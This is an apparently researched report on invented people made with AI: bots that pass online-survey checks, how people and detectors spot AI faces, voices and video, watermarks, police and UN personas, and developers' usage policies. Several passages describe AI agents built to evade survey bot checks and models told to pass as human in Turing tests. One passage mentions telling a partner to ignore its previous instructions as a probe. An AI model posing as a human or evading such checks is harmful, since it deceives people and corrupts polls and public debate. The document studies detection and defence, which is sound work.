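Invented people can also create a false consensus by answering surveys, without speaking to the people they mislead. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, that fills in online questionnaires. It takes on an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and types slowly with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It also declined most tasks that would have revealed unusual ability, such as reciting the American constitution.

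Westwood then told the program to favour one party or the other. With ordinary instructions, 38% of its personas preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. The share rose to 97% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The personas reported much the same party membership throughout, so a pollster checking the party balance would not have noticed anything wrong.

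Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had an average of about 1,600 respondents. Westwood did not infiltrate any of them, and the fake respondents would have needed accounts with a survey company and invitations to the right poll. Polls that choose people by postal address are probably immune.

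In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a questionnaire's checks is much easier than remaining undetected on a survey platform, because the better platforms track their members' devices and behaviour over time. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it. The objection is still sound, because Westwood never tested whether the program could keep up an identity on such a platform.

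Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on known AI agents, and kept the five that best distinguished the two groups. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Failure rates across platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in answers from a chatbot.

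Even without a political aim, these respondents can make an opinion look more common than it is. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed respondents who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

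A distorted poll may not change many voters' minds. In the large British experiment on political persuasion, telling an AI to point out what other people think made it no more persuasive than telling it only to persuade. But politicians and donors use polls to decide which policies and candidates to support, so a false result could affect their decisions even if voters ignored it.

Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never caught it, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned only $1. That would deter someone who fills in surveys for money. Someone who wanted to change the result of a poll could run 52 such agents for about $324, though getting 52 fake accounts into the same sample would be harder.

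## Can people or software tell that a person does not exist?

A survey company can question its respondents, but someone who comes across an invented doctor on Instagram usually has only a face, a voice and a few lines of text to judge by. Most research on detection tests whether people or software can tell that such material came from an AI system, which differs from telling whether the person exists. Checking faces for signs of AI would not reveal that "William", the YouTube commentator played by a hired actor, is invented, and it would wrongly flag a real woman who uses an AI-generated portrait to hide her face from strangers.

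### Faces

In 2022 the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid published experiments with faces from StyleGAN2, the same type of generator that produced Katie Jones's portrait. Their 315 participants told real faces from synthetic ones with 48% accuracy, about the same as guessing. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, a second group reached only 59% after training and feedback. A third group rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones. Nightingale and Farid suggested that synthetic faces look more average, and that people tend to trust average faces. The difference is at most about half a point on their seven-point scale, and they did not test whether people would be more likely to take advice from such a face.

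With a later generator, StyleGAN3, ordinary people did worse than guessing. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared them with "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. The ordinary participants identified 30–31% of the AI faces and the super-recognisers 41%. Both groups leaned towards answering "real", but that can't fully explain the result, because other ordinary participants who were shown a real face beside an AI one and asked to pick the AI face were right only 42% of the time. They must have found the AI faces more convincing than the photographs.

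Gray and colleagues then gave new volunteers about five minutes of training, pointing out typical flaws such as badly drawn hair or a single tooth in the middle of the mouth. After training, the ordinary volunteers identified 51% of the AI faces and the super-recognisers 64%. Part of the improvement came from volunteers being more willing to call any face fake. The ordinary volunteers still could not reliably tell AI faces from real ones, and the training will become less useful once generators stop making those mistakes.

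People are much better at spotting portraits from some newer generators. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time when judging whether portraits were real or AI-generated. ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 had made the AI versions from the real portraits in July 2025. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties, the age group that Harry Chang, the supplement seller, prefers as customers. But in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users were right only 54% of the time about pictures from another generator, Midjourney.

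The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap, since Pavão deliberately used difficult cases. A careful operator also chooses pictures that are hard to detect, generating a hundred faces and posting the most convincing one, so his audience may do no better than Pavão's users. Kim and colleagues also think people may be learning what AI pictures look like. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target", and any of these percentages could be out of date within a year.

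### Voices

An invented person's voice can be generated without copying anyone in particular, or it can be cloned from a real person. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested both kinds using software from the company ElevenLabs. Listeners judged the voices that copied no one to be human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for real voices. In a parallel experiment, they judged cloned voices to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

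Listeners identified AI voices as artificial more often when the voices were not cloned from a particular person. But listeners who had not yet been told that any of the voices were artificial rated the non-cloned voices slightly more trustworthy than real ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100). An operator who wants to avoid suspicion can still clone a stranger's voice for an invented person, since the audience would have no reason to recognise it.

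Other experiments with cloned voices had similar results. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 Mandarin speakers listened to 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards, their brain activity differed more clearly between the two kinds of speech, but they became barely better at telling them apart.

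Someone who is good at spotting AI-generated faces may not be good at spotting AI-generated voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 young adults on both and found no significant link between the two skills. The participants judged 65% of faces and 54% of voices correctly. Their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy with faces, but not with voices.

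### Video and live calls

Viewers are only a little better at judging video. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults watched silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from recent generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, and correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 viewers recognised 79% of the clips AI had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. Both experiments covered subjects such as nature and film scenes, so they are a rough guide to how people would judge a talking avatar.

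Xue and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were of each answer. Participants who were more confident than their accuracy justified tended to classify more videos as human-made and were more willing to share them. This is a correlation, and people may not actually share the clips they say they would. Still, the people who share fakes may often be those who feel no need to check them.

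A live call should be harder for an AI, because it has to react. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paid 200 people to have video calls without telling them they would be talking to an AI agent instructed to pass as human. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and 1% said they never had. Participants mentioned odd movements, facial expressions and tone of voice. The agents also took nearly four seconds on average to reply, while English speakers usually take about a quarter of a second.

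These figures probably overstate how well people detected the AI. Participants were asked how long it had taken them to realise that they were talking to an AI, which revealed that it was one, and few people like to admit that a machine fooled them. Even so, a call seems to be a much better way to detect a wholly artificial person than a picture or recording. It works less well against the romance scammers in Southeast Asia, who have a real worker take the call using face-swapping software.

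### Text conversation

In a typed conversation, people can't see each other's faces, and a delay seems normal. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges exchange messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the human. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to convince the judge that it was human. In one of two versions, they also instructed it to adopt the persona of a young introvert who used slang and knew internet culture.

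When the model was told to seem human but given no persona, judges took it for the human 36% of the time. With a persona, it was chosen 73% of the time, far more often than the real person it was competing with. The same persona raised the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 from 38% to 56%. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after testing five prompts, so others might work less well.

The judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, a warning that the target of a romance scam doesn't get. They made small talk in 61% of the games, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Judges did best when they said something bizarre to see how a partner would react, or told a partner to ignore its previous instructions, which few people would try with someone they hoped to meet.

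### How detection software works

Developers usually build a detector by training a program on many files labeled as real or AI-generated. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* describes the differences that such programs use for faces, including visible flaws, unnatural symmetry, and the frequency spectrum, which is roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail in a picture. The program gives each new file a score, and whoever runs it decides how high the score must be for the file to count as fake.

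Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%. One detector in the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) has an AUC of around 99% on standard research collections and about 80% on fakes gathered from the internet.

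Detectors do worse outside the laboratory partly because each generator leaves its own traces, and a detector trained on old generators has no examples of those left by a new one. Platforms also compress uploaded files, which removes fine detail and many of the traces. In addition, a detector can score well just by recognising compression if the real pictures in a collection are compressed and the fake ones are not. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) mentions a popular collection of images in which differences in compression and resolution distorted the results.

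*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. The AUC of freely available detectors was 45–50% lower on these fakes than on the research collections. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that the best commercial detector was right 82% of the time, and that a simple free detector reached 81% with better tuning. Better tuning could therefore have prevented some of the failure, but 81% is still too low for a platform to delete accounts based on the result.

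Videos of invented people can also be harder to detect because many detectors learned from face swaps, in which an AI changes part of a genuine recording and may leave a mismatch between the new face and its surroundings. A fully generated video has no inserted face to create that mismatch. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 20,000 generated videos of people. Detectors that examine faces scored an average of 27 AUC points lower on these videos than on an older collection of manipulated videos, and lost another 23 points under heavy compression. Extra training on the new videos closed the gap but made the detectors worse at catching the old fakes.

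General-purpose AI models may avoid this problem, since they don't depend on training for one kind of fake. When Kim and colleagues gave 19 models the same portraits as their human participants, the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, ahead of people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also classed 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Over six runs with different labelled examples, the models' answers changed at least once on about a quarter of the pictures. The test used clean portraits, not screenshots of compressed videos.

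Software did worse than people on the live calls. The best video detector had an error rate of 33%. A text detector working from transcripts had error rates of 8% for one company's avatars and 23% for another's, so invented people may be easier to detect from their words than from their faces.

People working together may notice things that neither software nor a lone viewer would. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) looks at r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious media together. Someone in such a group may know the subject. A veteran, for example, could have seen that Jessica Foster held several incompatible ranks, even if nothing about her face looked wrong.

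### Searching for an original

Reverse image search converts a picture into a numerical fingerprint and looks for similar fingerprints among pictures already on the web. It helped investigators trace "Luna" to Debbie Nederlof because Nederlof had posted the photographs first. A newly generated face has no earlier copy, so the search will return nothing, a few lookalikes, or the persona's own accounts.

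An image search that finds no match is weak evidence that a person does not exist, because many real people have never posted a public photograph. The search can still help when an operator uses one generated face for several people. Finding the same "nurse" under three names in three states is good evidence that all three are fake. An operator can avoid this by generating a new face for each account, which costs almost nothing.

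### Patterns across accounts

Investigators often have more success examining groups of accounts than individual faces. They map which accounts share features that unconnected people probably wouldn't, such as an odd caption, a profile picture or a habit of posting within minutes of one another. Three pro-Trump avatars, for example, had identical captions that were all missing the same space after a comma. Many real people make that mistake, but three unconnected accounts are unlikely to have written the same caption with the same error.

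The network those avatars belonged to had many other such links. The Star reports that at least 13 of its accounts had the same ungrammatical biography. Others used the same sound effects or followed one another. The pro-Russian personas that Graphika found on Telegram used some of the same profile pictures and changed their profiles at the same time.

No single link between accounts is conclusive. Real supporters of a candidate also repeat slogans, follow one another and all start posting when a debate ends, so an investigator needs several kinds of link, preferably including some that enthusiasm cannot explain. For example, strangers have no obvious reason to change their profile pictures in the same minute.

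Language models make wording less useful as evidence. An operator can ask for 300 versions of a caption, each with its own vocabulary and mistakes, and a search for identical text will find nothing. Investigators can search for similar meanings instead, but they will also pick up real people who hold the same opinion. It is unclear how much harder this makes their work. Whoever ran the Telegram personas used a language model, but the personas still had similar phrasing, perhaps because they shared prompts. Timing and reused pictures are also clues, though a more careful operator can vary those. Login records are harder to disguise, but usually only the platform has them.

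This method also requires a group of accounts to study, so it would not have helped an editor who received one article from one of the invented Western journalists run from Iran. It shows that accounts share an operator, which is enough to expose a fake crowd but doesn't prove that a particular member is invented.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

A detector can look for a mark that the generator is designed to add, rather than for accidental traces. Nightingale and Farid recommended such marks in 2022, and lawmakers in some places have since required AI companies to add them.

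A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself. An image generator can make changes to many pixels that are too small to see, but that a matching program can detect by examining the whole picture. A sound generator can do the same with a recording. A text generator can slightly favour certain words according to a secret rule, and a program that has the rule can check whether those words appear more often than expected. The check needs a fairly long passage, so it is little use on a six-word comment. Another model can also remove the pattern by rewriting the text.

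*Signed metadata* is a record, attached to the file, of details such as which program made it and when. The company that makes the program adds a digital signature, which it calculates from the record and the file's contents using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record since it was signed. The signature is very hard to forge, but it is easily lost because a screenshot is a new file without the record, and some platforms strip metadata from everything users upload.

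Watermarks generally survive a screenshot because they are part of the picture. Heavy compression, cropping, filming the screen with a phone or redrawing the picture with a second AI model can damage them. If a camera digitally signs its recordings, someone can also film a screen showing an invented person and get a video with a genuine signature.

An operator can also choose a generator that adds no mark. Several of the best are free to download, and users who run one on their own computer can usually turn off any marking. Leotta and colleagues made all their videos with free downloadable models and left out commercial generators, partly because the visible watermarks would have made detection too easy.

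Marking is therefore most useful against people who use popular tools and take no precautions, as with the accounts in Moldova whose portraits still had OpenAI's watermark in the corner. A mark is good evidence that AI made or altered a file, but the person shown may still be real, because many real people retouch their portraits with AI. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a file is genuine.

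### Why a good detector still flags real people

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the accounts it flags, because most accounts belong to real people. Suppose that 2% of a platform's accounts are synthetic, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the real ones. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would correctly flag 1,900 of the 2,000 synthetic accounts and wrongly flag 980 of the 98,000 real ones. About 34% of the 2,880 flagged accounts would therefore belong to real people.

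When synthetic accounts are rare, false alarms matter more than missed fakes. The table applies Kim and colleagues' results to the same 100,000 accounts, assuming a platform judges each account by one portrait.

| Who judges | Synthetic accounts caught | Real accounts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 95% | 1% | 66% |
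| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% | 54% |
| Average adult | 85% | 14% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 8% |

Claude Fable 5 misses no fakes, but more than nine in ten of the accounts it flags would belong to real people. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is based on one false alarm among 66 real photographs, so its true false-alarm rate could be quite different. Researchers would have to test a detector on thousands of real people to show that it wrongly flags only 1% of them.

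Flagged accounts are more likely to be synthetic if investigators narrow the search first. If they run the detector from the example only on accounts that share captions or timing with known fakes, and 20% of those accounts are synthetic, about 96% of the flagged accounts will be synthetic. A second detector also helps, but less so if both make the same mistakes, for instance on badly compressed photographs.

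A platform that ran the detector on 100 million accounts would wrongly flag 980,000 people. Most could prove they exist by sending in a passport, but a dissident who posts under a false name could not safely do that. Proof of personhood is attractive partly because it offers a way to show that an account belongs to a human being without revealing which one.

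## When is it acceptable to speak through an invented person?

A dissident who posts under a false name and hides her face behind an AI-generated portrait looks much like a synthetic persona. A blanket ban on speaking through invented people would silence her as well as the fake doctors who sell supplements. It would also stop some police stings, much satire, and advertisements featuring models that are openly computer-generated.

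### Fiction, satire and pen names

In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift wrote as a public-spirited gentleman who recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Swift did not announce that the gentleman was invented, but readers have to realise this to get the joke, whereas a seller's invented customer persuades only people who think the customer is real.

In 1722, when he was 16, Benjamin Franklin sent his brother's Boston newspaper a series of letters from "Silence Dogood", a middle-aged widow he had invented. He wanted people to believe she was real, and his brother printed the letters without knowing who had written them. Few people hold this against Franklin now. The letters mostly offered opinions and jokes, which readers could judge for themselves whoever wrote them.

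People at risk have a better excuse than Franklin had, and they often need readers to believe something more serious. Suppose a woman writes under a false name that she saw police shoot a protester. If she did see it, her report is true even though her name, face and home town are false. But her readers can't check whether she was there or has a grudge against the police, so they should probably give her account less weight than a named witness's, even if she needs the false name to stay safe.

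In 2011, during the Syrian uprising, the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* attracted readers around the world. It was supposedly written by a Syrian-American lesbian called Amina Arraf. After a post announced that armed men had seized her, people who tried to find her discovered that Tom MacMaster, an American student in Edinburgh, had written the blog. He had witnessed none of the events he described, and the photographs he used were of a woman living in London. He said that the narrator was fictional but the facts were true. Gay activists in Syria replied that he had put them in danger and made their own accounts easier to dismiss. A language model can help a real dissident by disguising a writing style that might identify her, but it also makes it easier to invent someone like Amina.

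### Influencers who admit to being artificial

Lil Miquela, a computer-generated singer and model, appeared on Instagram in 2016, and her followers argued about whether she was real. In 2018 the account announced that she was not human, which made her an openly fictional character rather than a synthetic persona. A shopper who now sees her wearing a jacket learns about as much as they would from a fashion illustration.

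In 2019 Miquela's makers released a video in which she described being sexually assaulted in a ride-share car. Many viewers were angry, including the singer Kehlani. The objection was that people who have been through such an assault take a risk when they talk about it, and a company had used a story like theirs for a character who could not have lived it. Viewers could object to this even if they knew Miquela was not a real woman.

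### Hiding a victim's face

For the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), director David France interviewed gay and lesbian people fleeing persecution and used AI to replace their faces with those of volunteers. He told viewers about the disguise at the start. The new faces showed the speakers' own expressions, which a blur would have hidden, and the speakers told their own stories.

Amnesty International had a similar motive in 2023, when it used AI-generated pictures to illustrate police violence in Colombia. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes that Amnesty wanted to avoid exposing real protesters and had marked the pictures as AI-generated. One showed riot police gripping a screaming girl with a Colombian flag. Amnesty withdrew the pictures after critics said they endangered its credibility.

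France disguised people who were really speaking, but the girl in Amnesty's picture had never been at a protest. The picture could illustrate police violence but was not evidence of it, and a human-rights organisation depends on people trusting its evidence. The United Nations took down a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025). A re-enactment can be based on a real victim's account, but viewers may struggle to tell which details came from her and which came from the image generator.

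### Charity appeals without a photographer

Charities also use AI to make pictures of poverty in general. A University of East Anglia study examined 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Plan International and the World Health Organization. Nearly 70% were meant to look like photographs, and poverty was the most common theme.

The charities had labelled 85% of the images, but the labels did not prevent a backlash. Of more than 400 public comments, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of AI, 122 were about the quality of the pictures, and only 80 discussed the cause. Where a charity had not disclosed its use of AI, commenters tried to work out whether the pictures were real. These numbers don't show that AI images reduce donations, because the study had no matching campaigns with photographs and most people who see an appeal never comment on it. But they do suggest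 that an AI image in a famine appeal can draw attention to the use of AI rather than to the famine.

Defenders of these images argue that nobody has to relive a trauma in front of a camera or see her worst day on a poster. The East Anglia researchers take this argument seriously, and found that some commenters did too. But donors often wanted an "authentic witness", even if the beneficiary lost privacy as a result. That preference is not obviously admirable, because a donor who insists on seeing a real starving child is asking the child to give up privacy so that the donor can feel certain.

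Critics reply that the pictures can harm people who never appear in them. *The elephant in the room*, an article about global health images, explains that image generators learn from decades of stereotyped photographs and produce more of the same. Arsenii Alenichev, who researches such images, calls the result "poverty porn 2.0". Consent is another problem. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* (2023) notes that people often see AI images as a way to sidestep consent and safeguarding. A charity that invents a mother and child can show the child as a victim without asking a real mother, who could refuse.

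AI-generated pictures of poverty are now sold to charities and other buyers. In *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, Benest (2025) finds it more alarming that sellers clearly label the pictures as AI, because buyers know this and want them anyway. Donors see the label only if the charity passes it on.

### A refugee and a fighter at the United Nations University

In 2025, researchers at the United Nations University, a research institution connected to the UN, created "Amina", a video avatar that speaks as an invented middle-aged refugee in the Metche camp in Chad. They also created "Abdalla", who represents a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that many of the camp's residents fled. Both characters represent types of people rather than specific individuals.

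*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes how these AI agents work. An agent first collects material about the population it represents, including surveys, aid agencies' reports, local news, religious texts and social-media posts. When a user asks a question, the system searches this material for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to compose an answer in character. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a reporter asks Amina, one of these agents, how she is, and she replies that she is "hanging in there" and trying to keep her children safe.

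Aid workers could use Amina to learn what refugees need, or to make a quick case to donors. Albrecht argues that the usual ways of learning what refugees need have serious flaws. Interpreters are often untrained, and people may change their answers when they think the questioner controls their food. Face-to-face interviews were dangerous during the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, so simulated answers might have been better than none.

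To test Amina, the researchers asked her 20 questions from four surveys that were not in her collection, and 16 of her answers matched the survey results. With so few questions, her true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The published surveys may also have been in the language model's training data. The test relied on existing surveys of real refugees, but Amina would be most useful where there are none. Her single answer to a question also doesn't show how much people in the camp disagree. Albrecht cites Boelaert and colleagues, who found in 2024 that simulated answers vary too little and match particular social groups poorly.

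*The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports a more basic objection from practitioners at a workshop on the avatars. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of them "can tell their stories as real human beings". Others worried that the avatars would play down suffering or reinforce bias.

This objection is strongest against using Amina to appeal to donors. A real refugee could often speak to them by video, and she could ask them questions or might tell them something the agency would rather they didn't hear, such as that the food it distributes is bad. The objection is weaker in an epidemic, when the alternative may be guesswork, though an agency with a cheap avatar has less reason to go back and ask people once it is safe.

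Albrecht does not propose the avatar Amina as a finished product, and recommends giving refugee-led organisations from Darfur the power to approve, change or direct such systems. That would give refugees some control over how the avatar represents them. But the avatar generates each answer during the conversation, so the organisations could approve its design without having approved the answers it later gives donors.

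Using Abdalla to rehearse negotiations is easier to defend. Negotiators already practise on colleagues, who may know little about how an armed group thinks. If the simulation is wrong, they could learn tactics that fail with a real commander. But they know they are rehearsing, and nobody loses a chance to be heard.

### Police officers and their personas

Undercover work is different because it cannot succeed if the audience knows the person is invented. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes a Michigan officer who set up a dating-app profile for "Caleb" with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy. A man wrote to Caleb and asked his age. According to the officer's affidavit, the man continued after hearing that Caleb was 15, sent explicit messages for days and drove to meet him. Police arrested him when he got out of his car.

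Officers posed as teenagers long before the Michigan case, and in 2013 the Dutch children's charity Terre des Hommes used a computer-generated girl, "Sweetie", to talk to men online. With an AI picture, investigators do not have to use a photograph of a real child. In the Michigan case, a person wrote Caleb's messages, the suspect made the first approach, and he had a clear opportunity to stop, all of which a court can examine.

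Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police a product called Overwatch, which provides AI personas that chat with suspects by text message and on social media. In *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, a 2025 investigation produced with support from *Wired*, 404 Media used public records to show that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The intended targets included "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists as well as suspected traffickers.

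*AI Honeypots*, a critical article in Criminal Legal News, describes some of the personas. "Jason" is a shy, bilingual 14-year-old whose family comes from Ecuador. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, who has Yemeni parents and speaks the right dialect of Arabic. Few small police departments have an officer who could play both, which is part of the product's appeal. The company's founder said its main goal was to bring traffickers to justice and help their victims, and that disclosing details could endanger those victims.

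Secrecy about a live investigation is reasonable, but in Pinal County, Arizona, it extended to an elected official who helped oversee the spending. When Kevin Cavanaugh, a county supervisor, asked how the programme worked, the chief deputy said "it's essentially trade secrets". The county had spent nearly half a million dollars, and after six months the sheriff had no arrests to report, though his office was following a lead about arson. The product may still be useful, but the county cannot tell whether it is failing or only starting slowly without knowing how it works.

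Criminal Legal News also asks what happens if a persona encourages a trafficking victim to harm herself, or if police leave messages out of the record. Human supervision and complete, tamper-proof logs would reduce both risks, but they would do less about personas that befriend protesters. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* points out that the First Amendment protects what real college protesters are doing. If students suspect that a new member is a police bot, they may stop organising with strangers, even if no persona ever joins them.

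A persona might also cause the offence it is supposed to detect. Massive Blue's example personas included an "external recruiter for protests". In the British petition experiments, a conversation with an AI made people considerably more likely to sign, and a similar conversation might persuade a hesitant student to block a road. Such products were still on offer in August 2026, when KASU's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* mentioned a company marketing AI personas to police departments across the United States.

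### Four questions

The disagreements in these cases mostly come down to four questions:

1. Does the audience know that the speaker is invented?
2. Does the speaker offer a claimed experience as evidence?
3. Is somebody hiding the true sponsor?
4. Does one source pose as many?

Abdalla and the pro-Russian accounts that Graphika found on Telegram give opposite answers to all four.

| Question | Abdalla, as a practice opponent | The Telegram personas |
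|---|---|---|
| Does the audience know? | Yes, negotiators choose to practise on an avatar | No |
| Claimed experience as evidence? | No, his answers are for rehearsal | Yes, some posed as Americans living on the southern border |
| Hidden sponsor? | No, the university put its name to him | Yes |
| One source posing as many? | No | Yes, with more than 500 accounts |

The answer is mixed for most uses. It was fine for the Chechen witnesses to offer their experiences as evidence because those experiences were real. Amina's critics and defenders can agree that users know she is artificial and who made her. They disagree mainly about whether to treat her answers as evidence of what refugees think. The dissident hides her identity for safety, but if she invents ten neighbours who also saw the shooting, she misleads readers about how many people saw it.

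Caleb and a police persona posing as a college protester both deceive their targets and hide the police behind them. They differ in the justification for the deception. The man who wrote to Caleb revealed his own intentions before police arrested him, and a judge can review what the officer did. A student who attends a protest has given the police no comparable reason to deceive her, and if the operation never leads to a charge, a court may never review it. Good intentions are not enough to justify the deception, as University of Zurich researchers found when they used an invented trauma counsellor to argue with people on Reddit.

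## Do AI developers' rules cover people who do not exist?

Anyone who uses a commercial AI model to write as an invented trauma counsellor has agreed to the developer's rules, which are called a usage policy or an acceptable use policy. These rules are part of each customer's contract. If a customer breaks them, the company can suspend or close the account, even if the customer has done nothing illegal.

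An *identity-based rule* applies only when a customer depicts or impersonates a real person or organisation. A *deception-based rule* applies when a customer misleads an audience about who is speaking, whether or not the speaker is real. The makers of the beetroot advertisements would have broken both kinds of rule if they had copied a real influencer's face without her permission, but if they invented the women, they could have broken only a deception-based rule.

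Identity-based rules are simpler to apply, because the company only needs to know who is in a picture and whether that person agreed to it. A deception-based rule requires the company to know what the audience will believe, which depends on where the customer posts the picture and what the caption says.

### Fake personas and false identities

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most explicit rules about invented people. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents. Anthropic bans "fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" that customers create to mislead people about where a message comes from, whether they are dealing with a human, or "how widely a view is held". Its examples are sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews.

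This rule applies whatever the motive for the deception. TikTok and its critics disagreed about whether spammers or propagandists ran the 304 accounts with pro-Trump avatars, but either group would break the rule by passing the avatars off as real supporters. Anthropic also bans customers from hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence the public. Another clause forbids planting content with a false author where search engines or AI systems will pick it up. That nearly covers the invented experts whom companies placed in British newspapers to improve their search rankings.

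SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the Grok chatbot, doesn't mention personas but has much the same effect, because it prohibits fake accounts and falsifying "identities, credentials, signatures, endorsements" and other information. An invented doctor has a false identity and false credentials, and is usually endorsing something.

### What counts as impersonation?

All the large developers ban impersonation, but only some of the bans are worded to cover invented people. SpaceXSI bans deceptively impersonating "a real person", which plainly excludes them. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" in order to deceive, which doesn't cover Jessica Foster because she never lived. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans impersonating "another individual" without consent or legal right, a condition that makes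 sense only if someone exists who could consent.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" without specifying who must be impersonated. In ordinary English, a man can impersonate a police officer without pretending to be any particular officer, so an invented doctor might count as impersonation. The ban on "deceit" covers the invented doctor either way. A more detailed rule, based on identity, prohibits using "someone's likeness" without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether the result is authentic.

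Google and Meta both have other rules that can apply to an invented person. Google prohibits misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health and finance, which fits the fake doctors on Instagram. It also prohibits deceiving people by claiming that AI-generated content was "created solely by a human". That rule fits an invented customer less well, because a woman in a video who praises a liver supplement makes no claim about who produced the video.

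Google added the word "solely" later. An earlier version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* banned claiming that content "was created by a human". Under the present wording, a seller could admit to "a little help from AI" with a testimonial that a model wrote entirely, without claiming that a human was the sole author. He would still be breaking Google's general ban on "deceptive actions". The change may simply protect people who use AI to polish their own writing. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that simplifying the language had introduced no new policies and did not affect enforcement.

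Meta's version is broader because it forbids customers from presenting any of the model's output as human-generated, which covers every sockpuppet whose posts come from the model. The same clause was already in Meta's 2023 *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*.

### Reviews, testimonials and advertisements

Anthropic's and Meta's rules mention fake reviews, but Google's rules and OpenAI's general policy do not. FilmSpark, a small AI video service, explicitly bans fake "reviews, testimonials, or endorsements" in a separate clause from the one that protects real individuals from impersonation.

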